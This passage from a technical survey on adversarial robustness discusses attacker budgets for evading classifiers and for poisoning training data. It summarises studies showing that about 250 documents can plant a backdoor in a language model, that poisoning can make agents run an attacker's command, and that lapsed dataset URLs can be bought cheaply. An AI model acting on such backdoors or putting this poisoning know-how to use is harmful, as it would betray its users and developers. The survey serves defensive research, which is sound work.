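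The argument is valid, but it requires a low estimate for the whole change, and low estimates for each feature don't guarantee that. The stolen British MasterCard from the earlier example changes both the card type and the billing country for $20. If a defender estimates $15 for the card type and $10 for the billing country, both estimates are below the list prices, but they add up to $25. The defender would then wrongly believe that a fraudster with $22 can't make both changes.

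The defender also must not underestimate the attacker's budget or leave out feasible changes. The guarantee applies only if the model withstands every change in the assumed set, and training for a larger set doesn't ensure that it will. Chen and colleagues found that training with overly wide intervals produced spam detectors that were easier to evade.

The argument fails altogether if honest people also change their features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, point out that some of these changes help the defender, because they let a deserving person correct a wrong rejection. A defender who underestimates how hard features are to change will expect more of these corrections than actually occur.

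The school in the earlier example wanted to admit families with more than 200 books. It set the threshold at 300 because it believed that a book cost 0.02, so a family would buy up to 100 books to get a place worth 2.00. If a book actually costs 0.021, a family will buy at most 95, and only families that start with at least 205 get in. If every deserving family has between 201 and 204 books, the school rejects them all because its estimate was about 5% too low. In card fraud, underestimating the cost of disguising a payment remains safe because honest customers have no reason to disguise theirs.

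### Hardening a model on unrealistic changes

Realistic attacks are often too slow to use in training, so defenders may train on faster attacks that ignore the real constraints and hope the protection carries over to realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using three tasks, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

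For text classification, the DeepWordBug attack takes little computation and misspells important words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug texts but only 7.3% of the TextFooler ones.

For botnet detection, which identifies traffic from networks of hijacked computers, the attack that needed less computation was PGD. The realistic attack, FENCE, also follows the gradient but adjusts related features together to keep them consistent. All of the FENCE examples satisfied the known rules of network traffic, while none of the PGD examples did.

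The realistic attack on Windows malware, AIMED, edits the program file and runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that it still works. AIMED takes 45.3 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD, which takes 0.002 seconds. FENCE takes 7.9 times as long as PGD, and the two synonym attacks take 3.8 and 4.7 times as long as DeepWordBug.

The table gives robust accuracy against a realistic attack (TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED). Within each task, both kinds of training used the same number of altered examples.

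| Task | No hardening | Hardened on cheap attack | Hardened on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples worked for botnet detection, gave between 12% and 31% of the possible gain for text, and did almost nothing for malware detection. Using four times as many unrealistic, misspelled texts did not make the text models as robust as those trained on TextFooler, and raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change robust accuracy.

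The botnet result is less certain than the 100% figures suggest. The Rbot and Virut detectors were already poor, with AUCs of 63.5% and 80.0%, so most of the evidence comes from Neris. FENCE is also a gradient attack, and in tests by Simonetto and colleagues, attacks of this kind made other botnet detectors look far more robust than they were.

### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the direction and distance that the attacks move each example. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the unrealistic and realistic attacks move the example in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. They measure the size of a change as the distance moved divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate.

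| Task | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet: Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

This fits the malware failure, where PGD made tiny changes in a different direction from AIMED's large ones. It doesn't explain why protection carried over so much better for botnets than for text. The changes made by the two text attacks are about as similar in direction as those made by the botnet attacks, and more similar in size, yet the protection hardly carried over for text.

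Training on misspelled reviews left many weaknesses unfixed because those reviews clustered in a small region, while the TextFooler reviews spread much more widely. In the botnet data, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Which features an attack changes may therefore matter more than the overall direction and size of its changes, though three tasks are too few to confirm this.

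The malware test also included MoEvA2, an evolutionary attack whose examples obeyed all the researchers' feature rules. Training on these examples gave a robust accuracy of 75.8%, slightly worse than no hardening. MoEvA2 had changed only the byte-frequency features, where the rules were easy to satisfy, whereas AIMED also changed many features for imported functions. An attack can thus obey all the constraints and still produce examples unlike those the model needs to withstand.

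### Fixing the features that malware needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, had found a similar split in PDF malware detectors. Their realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file, uses a sandbox to check that the result still does harm, and breeds new versions from the best ones. Their cheap attack changes the features directly to minimise

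$$f(x)+\lambda\sum_i(x_i-x_{M,i})^2,$$

where f is the detector's score, x_M is the original malware and λ is the price of a change.

They then used a little knowledge of PDF files to correct the faster attack, making it leave "conserved" features alone. A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malware, such as the presence of a script that runs when the file opens. The corrected attack can still change all the other features. The detector SL2013 has 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and a newer version, Hidost, has 7 out of 961.

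The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed. SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure, while PDFRate uses its content.

| Detector | Original | Trained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numeric features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
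| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Making the uncorrected attacker stronger was a poor substitute for correcting the shape. When Tong and colleagues strengthened the attacker by cutting λ for SL2013 from 0.05 to 0.005, the model became slightly more robust but noticeably less accurate on ordinary files.

Statistics alone wouldn't have found the conserved features. When a standard method picked the eight most useful features of SL2013, it included only three conserved ones. A missing author name, for example, is a good sign of malware because attackers don't bother to add one, but they easily could.

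The detectors trained on EvadeML, a real attack, did badly against other attacks, however. Most of them caught none of the files altered by MalGAN, which only adds features to a malicious file, while the detectors trained with conserved features fixed caught them all. A single attack tool, even a realistic one, finds only some of the changes in the feasible set, so training on it alone amounts to assuming too small a set.

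Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack against the conserved features. PDF software accepts names written in hexadecimal codes, but the program that computes PDFRate's features didn't recognise these codes, so it missed important names in the file. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these attacks. The version of PDFRate trained with those features held fixed still resisted 98% of them, because it also used other features.

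### Training on every known edit

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, trained on a list of all the edits they considered possible instead of on one existing tool. Their model, part of a commercial antivirus product, reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. The attacker can add entries of any kind and replace most of them, but can't remove any.

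An algorithm learned by trial and error which edits got malware past the model. The researchers retrained the model on the results and repeated the cycle 15 times. For the final test, they trained a new attacking algorithm from scratch, so that the model couldn't succeed just by recognising the kinds of edits the old one made.

| Training | Attacks that succeed with up to 1,000 edits | With up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
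|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| On feasible edits | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these budgets are generous, and the gain did not reduce accuracy. However, the new attacker chose from the same list of edits as the old one, so the test shows that training can defend against a known list of edits, but not that the list is complete. The list leaves out removals because they would require the source code, but people who write their own malware have it.

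Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also edited the reports rather than the programs. Altering and rerunning the programs would have taken about seven years on their equipment, while editing the reports took 45 hours. They checked by hand, for a few programs, that real software could produce the edited behaviour.

### Several limits at once

A defender who is unsure which limit applies could train against all the likely ones. But protecting a model against one kind of change can weaken it against another. Kantchelian and colleagues found in 2015 that training tree ensembles against changes to a few features made them easier to evade when changes were measured by other distances. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that such a trade-off must exist for one simple kind of data.

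In an invented example, malicious inputs have one strong feature with the value 3 and nine weak features with the value 1. Legitimate inputs have −3 and −1 for the same features. One attacker can change every feature by up to 2, and another can change the features by up to 4 in total. Both can alter inputs of either class.

| Attacker | Rule that is always right | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 on every feature | Sign of the strong feature | It can't fall from 3 below 1 |
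| Up to 4 in total | Sign of the sum of the weak features | It can't fall from 9 below 5 |

No rule withstands both attackers. The first can lower every feature of a malicious input by 2, which leaves the strong feature at 1 and the weak features at −1. The second can produce the same input by raising the strong feature of a legitimate input from −3 to 1. The classes stay separate under either limit alone, but when both attacks are possible, the same input can come from either class, which lowers the best robustness any model can reach.

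When Tramèr and Boneh trained models on l∞, l1 and l2 attacks together, robust accuracy on MNIST was only 50%. They attribute part of the low accuracy to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become a poor guide for creating attacks, so the model is trained on weaker attacks than intended. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the limits themselves conflict. Attacks that mixed two kinds of change reduced accuracy further. A mixed change can fall outside all of the original limits, so defending against each one separately doesn't guarantee robustness to the mixture.

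Comparisons between methods for training against several limits depend heavily on how strong the attacks are. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares a newer method with Tramèr and Boneh's on CIFAR-10, using l∞ changes of up to 4/255 and l1 changes of up to 2,000/255. It notes that the earlier results might have been lower if the attacks had restarted from several random points, and it omits restarts from its own test to match.

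Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) observe in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that a defender who has a perfect attack for each set can easily search the combined set by running the attacks one after another.

For images, a different approach is to replace the separate norms with one set based on human vision, such as all images that people can't tell apart from the original. This would remove the need to choose between norms, but it would require a perfect measure of similarity, which is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

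### When the defender can only guess the costs

The school's 5% error shows what can happen when the data is unfavourable. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that an unfavourable dataset exists for every error in the assumed costs. They consider linear classifiers and people who all want to be accepted, with costs measured by a norm that weights the features differently. For any two different sets of weights, there is a dataset on which each set allows some classifier to be perfect. But on that dataset, every classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs can be no better than guessing under the true ones.

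That dataset is tailored to the mistake, so they also study two ordinary bell-shaped clusters. Let m be the distance from each cluster's centre to the midpoint between them, σ the spread, and ε the error in the defender's forecast of how far people can move towards acceptance. The extra classification error is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{m+\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\Big],$$

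where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. The first term is the accuracy with a correct forecast, which is the same as if nobody moved. A wrong forecast puts the boundary in the wrong place by ε, which helps one class a little and harms the other more. With m = 2σ, the formula gives:

| Error in the forecast of movement | Total classification error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
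| σ | 8.0% |
| 2σ | 25.0% |
| 4σ | 48.9% |

A small error in price can cause a large error in this forecast, especially for cheap features. An attacker willing to spend $1 can move a feature by 50 units at $0.02 per unit and by 100 units at $0.01, so a one-cent error changes the forecast by 50 units. The same one-cent error changes it by only about a hundredth of a unit if the price is $1.00 instead of $1.01.

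Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore replace the single estimate with a set C of plausible cost functions and minimise the worst result over the set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c\in C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_c(\theta)\big].$$

Here L_c is a loss that accounts for how people respond under cost c. For a linear classifier, the costs affect this loss only through one number, the most that anyone can change their score. The algorithm's inner search therefore covers only the possible values of that number, which is fast even when there are many features and each can have its own range of costs.

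In the school example, suppose a book costs between 0.01 and 0.04, so a place is worth between 50 and 200 books. With a threshold of 300, the school admits families that start with more than 100 books at the lowest cost and more than 250 at the highest. Its cutoff can therefore be as much as 100 books away from the intended 200. A threshold of 325 gives cutoffs between 125 and 275, which are at most 75 books off. If families are spread evenly over the range, this threshold has the smallest worst-case error.

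### Learning the limit from attacks

A defender who can't specify a plausible range may still be able to watch attackers. Montasser and colleagues study what a defender needs to observe when the allowed sets A(x) are completely unknown.

In the most favourable case studied, the defender has a perfect attack. For any model and labelled example, it either returns a successful change or confirms that none exists. The defender can then learn a robust classifier, but only if the family of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner that sees examples one at a time.

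This condition is much stricter than finite VC dimension, which is enough when the defender knows A. For example, rules that compare one number with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1. But an opponent can keep asking about a point halfway between the remaining possible thresholds and declare each answer wrong. The mistakes then never end if the number can take any value, though they stop after about 20 if it can take only a million values.

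Perfect attacks rarely exist in practice. With an imperfect one, such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only that the model will resist future attacks by the same attacker, provided that attacker doesn't learn or adapt. In a third version, the defender faces a live attacker, sees each successful attack with its true label, and updates the model. Here they guarantee a limit on the total number of successful attacks.

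*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes the defender sees even less. In each round, the defender publishes a linear classifier, receives one person's features and then learns that person's true label. Only people who deserve rejection alter their features, as spammers do. The defender never learns their original features or how hard those features are to change, and this difficulty can differ from person to person.

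The defender learns by publishing slightly different classifiers and recording the losses. This works reliably if the loss has no local minima above the global minimum, and Dong and colleagues give conditions on the cost function that ensure this. The cost must depend only on the change, be convex, and grow faster than linearly with distance, as squared distance does. A fixed cost per unit grows only linearly. Since people in their model want the highest score they can get, they would then keep changing their data without limit if each unit of change added more to their score than to their cost.

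Over many rounds, the defender's average loss comes close to the average loss the best single classifier would have had once people responded to it.

| Method | What the defender must have or observe | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld | Unaltered labelled data, the value of acceptance and a set containing the true costs | The smallest worst-case loss over that set, from one release |
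| Montasser and colleagues, perfect attack | Unaltered labelled data, and an answer for any model and example | Low robust error |
| Montasser and colleagues, live attacker | Each successful attack and its true label | A limit on successful attacks |
| Dong and colleagues | Altered features and true labels, over many rounds | Average loss close to that of the best fixed classifier |

The last two methods learn from attacks that have already done harm. That is acceptable for a spam filter, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld designed their method for decisions such as financial regulation and vaccination policy, where the defender may have only one attempt or can't accept even one bad round.

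### When prices fall

A model can also lose its protection without any change to the model or its training data. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model to resist fraudsters who spend up to $10, when a new card costs $20, a new device $0.10 and a new email domain $0.20. If the price of a card falls to $12, it is still over the fraudster's budget. If it falls to $9, the fraudster can make all three changes for $9.30, a combination the model wasn't trained to resist.

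If all prices fall by the same proportion, the defender can predict the effect from old results. For example, if every price halves, the cost c*(x) of the cheapest successful change to each input also halves, so the robust error at an attacker budget of $10 equals the old robust error at $20. If only some prices fall, a different change may become the cheapest, so the defender has to run the search again.

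The guarantee of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld still holds when prices change, as long as they stay within the assumed set. A defender who expects a price to fall can include the lower price from the start but will lose some accuracy. Dong and colleagues allow costs to change in every round, but they compare the defender with the best single classifier for the whole period. If cards cost $20 in the first half of the period and $5 in the second, even that classifier may be too strict at first or too lenient later. A defender could match it and still lose money that a retrained model would have saved.

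## Budgets for altering training data

The limits described so far apply to an attacker who alters inputs to a trained model. For an attacker who poisons the training data, researchers instead limit how many records the attacker controls. Someone who controls a training record can usually write anything in it, so a limit on how much each record may change would describe few real attackers.

Let T be the clean training set, U the poisoned one and f_U the model trained on U. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure the size of an attack as |T ⊖ U|, the number of records that appear in one set but not the other. With a budget of ρ records, the robust error is

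$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{U:\,|T\ominus U|\le\rho}\mathbf{1}\{f_U(x)\neq y\}\Big].$$

This formula lets the attacker poison the data differently for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned set before training and use it against every target, so the formula is pessimistic.

Adding or removing a record counts as one change. Replacing a record counts as two, because it removes one record and adds another. Changing a label is also a replacement, but studies of attackers who can change only labels count each changed label as one.

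Whether an attacker can add, remove or replace training data depends on their access. Anyone who publishes on the web may add text to a future dataset, but removing somebody else's text is harder. An attacker who takes over a web address can replace the content that was there.

| Budget | Example | If the dataset grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.1% of the records | The attacker controls ten times as many records |
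| Count | 250 records | The attacker's share falls to a tenth |
| Money | $60 | The effect depends on the price of a record |
| Access | Pages the attacker can write on | The effect depends on how much of that text reaches the dataset |

### Why researchers used fractions

Expressing the budget as a fraction of the data comes from statistics and early learning theory. In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each record comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and the attacker chooses Q. In the malicious noise model, the attacker has a fixed probability of getting to replace each record.

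Expressing the attacker's budget as a fraction of the data makes sense for anything that behaves like an average. Suppose a defender averages m numbers between 0 and 1, and an attacker replaces k of them. The average moves by at most k/m. Collecting more data shrinks this limit toward zero if k is fixed, but leaves it unchanged if k/m is fixed, so the fraction looked like the cautious assumption.

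It still suits attackers who want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on clean data. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. With those held fixed, an attacker who controls k of m tokens (pieces of words) does damage of about C(k/m)^a, which shrinks as m grows.

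If the attacker's budget is a fixed fraction of the training data, a targeted attack on a large model requires an enormous amount of text. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in language models by controlling 0.1% of the training data. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to write 260 million of them to control 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed fraction, larger models would be safer, because few people could place that much text.

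### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents the same while the models and their datasets grew. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Theirs was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

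They trained models of four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The table compares 250 documents with the older assumption of 0.1%, using the average poisoned document's length of 1,680 tokens.

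| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents that make up 0.1% | Share held by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200.

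"Near-constant" is a fair but coarse description. The number of poisoned examples needed lies between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could still more than double from the smallest model to the largest. Model size and the amount of data also grew together in the main comparison. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. A fine-tuning test separates the effects of model size and data better. The researchers took an existing model and trained it further, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

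Souly and colleagues note that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. They also didn't check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the realistic safety training that follows. In a separate test, where a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

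### Harder behaviours

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex and more dangerous behaviour. The models were agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a command the attacker chose. The backdoor had to survive three stages of clean training after pretraining.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text and gave the largest model (4 billion parameters) 32 attempts at each prompt. It ran the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that users might write themselves, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. With less poison, the rate for the rare string was 0.8% at a poisoned share of 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. These last two rates each come from a single run, so the difference between them is probably noise.

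Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment had only a faint effect, so 250 can't be a general threshold for backdoors. But the experiment doesn't show that the fraction of poisoned documents is what matters either. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the count and the fraction always changed together.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data depends on more than the number of poisoned examples, even for a behaviour as simple as answering someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples, while 1,500 still worked among 400,000 clean ones. When the size of the training set was fixed, the effect rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. More poison therefore doesn't always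 make an attack stronger, although an attacker with a large budget doesn't have to use all of it.

### Paying for records

A count of poisoned records doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to gain control of them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the price of doing so. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses have lapsed since the list was made, and whoever registers them decides what later users download.

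At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset priced. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Because one purchase can cover many images, adding up a fixed price per record would be misleading. The same problem arose with the stolen card that changed two features at once.

The average price also understates the cost of a targeted attack, which needs images with suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated one on their own copy of the data, using 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose addresses would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and a similar attack made a safety filter reject a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack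 and found none.

The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks. These checks store a fingerprint of each file, so a user can reject a file that has changed since the maintainers collected it. The checks can also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.01% of each.

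Fingerprints don't help if the poison is already there when the maintainers collect the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text posted on other people's web pages would reach a language model's training set. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of simulated comments there survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages.

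This budget depends on the defender as well as the attacker, because an attacker needs more attempts to get past stricter filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document experiment but kept about two-thirds of the biased claims.

They poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, and clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15% in one with 709 million. The agent experiment showed the opposite trend, with the attack's success rate after clean training rising from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. The two behaviours are very different, and neither study included models close in size to the largest in use.

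### Voting across separate parts

Levine and Feizi turn a limit on the number of records into a guarantee. Their defence, partition voting, works like this:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k parts, using only the record's own contents. Adding or removing a record therefore never moves another one.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of records, so that the same part always produces the same model.
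3. For a new input, each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

Each added or removed record affects one part and so at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives any

$$\rho=\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

changes, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the defender breaks ties. The division by 2 is there because a vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two.

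If the vote is 40 to 9, 15 changes can't alter the answer, because they leave the vote at 25 to 24 at worst. A sixteenth could reverse it. The guarantee holds for only seven replacements, because each can affect two parts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data.

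The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column shows how many records an attacker can add or remove with half of all test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Data | Parts | Average records per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
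|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and less secure. More parts mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but the models became so poor that they often disagreed.

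The defense works much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then safely learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Partition voting suits a count much better than a fraction. Even a unanimous vote among k models survives at most k/2 changes. To withstand changes to a fraction η of m records, the defender therefore needs at least 2ηm parts, which leaves each model with an average of at most

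$$\frac{m}{2\eta m}=\frac{1}{2\eta}$$

records. For η = 0.1%, that is 500 records, whether the dataset has a million records or a billion. Against a fixed count of 250 changes, the defender needs at least 500 parts, and the amount of data in each part grows with the dataset.

Even so, the method is a poor fit for large language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The defender would also have to run all 500 models to answer each question.

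*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee of partition voting by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean records, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. If this is right, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few records as possible. The number of poisoned records that can be tolerated could also grow with the dataset, which didn't happen when Souly and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way.

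When the budget is a fraction of the training data, guarantees usually bound only the model's average error, often by a multiple of that fraction, and assume that the clean data and the test data come from the same distribution. Partition voting covers individual answers without that assumption, but it guarantees only that poisoning won't change an answer, which may be wrong even without poisoning.

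### Attackers who see the data first

Attackers with the same budget can differ in what they know when they use it. An oblivious attacker must choose what to add or remove before the defender draws a sample, while an adaptive attacker sees the sample first. Someone who buys web addresses from a published list is closer to an adaptive attacker. Someone who posts comments without knowing which pages a developer will collect is closer to an oblivious one.

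Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study how much this matters when a learner estimates the distribution its data comes from. They define the budget η as the number of records added or removed, divided by the size of the clean sample. An attacker who adds records equal to 10% of the clean sample therefore contributes 9.1% of the final data. A class of distributions is robustly learnable if, for some constant α, a large enough sample gives an error of at most αη plus an arbitrarily small margin, with high probability.

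Their theorem states that some classes are learnable without an attacker but not robustly learnable against an adaptive attacker, whether that attacker adds records or removes them. Together with results by Ben-David and colleagues from 2023, it answers whether every learnable class is also robustly learnable:

| Attacker | Adds records | Removes records |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Yes | No |
| Adaptive | No | No |

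Seeing the sample helps an attacker choose what to change. In a simplified example, the data consists of random numbers drawn from a hidden set, plus a few rare records that identify the set. An attacker who can see the sample and remove records can find the rare ones and delete them, and the learner can then no longer tell which set the numbers came from.

An attacker who can only add records must forge records that name a false set. Suppose the true set is every whole number from 1 to a million, and the sample contains 100 of them. An adaptive attacker picks a set of half a million numbers that includes all 100, and adds records that name it. If the smaller set were the true one, the attacker would add records that name the larger set. The learner sees the same kind of data in both cases, so it can't do better than guess. An oblivious attacker would have to choose the half-million numbers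 before seeing the sample, and about half the sample would then fall outside the false set, which would show that it is false.

With enough data, the learner could tell the two sets apart by how often numbers repeat, so the proof needs sets that grow with the sample. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived". Blanc and colleagues had shown that for many statistical tasks, a method that works against oblivious attackers also works against adaptive ones if the learner draws a larger sample and uses a random part of it. The extra data grows with the logarithm of the number of possible records, so this result doesn't cover a problem with unlimited possible records.

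The guarantee for partition voting holds no matter when the attacker chooses the changes. It covers every poisoned training set within the allowed number of changes, including one designed by someone who has read all the data and knows which record goes to which model.
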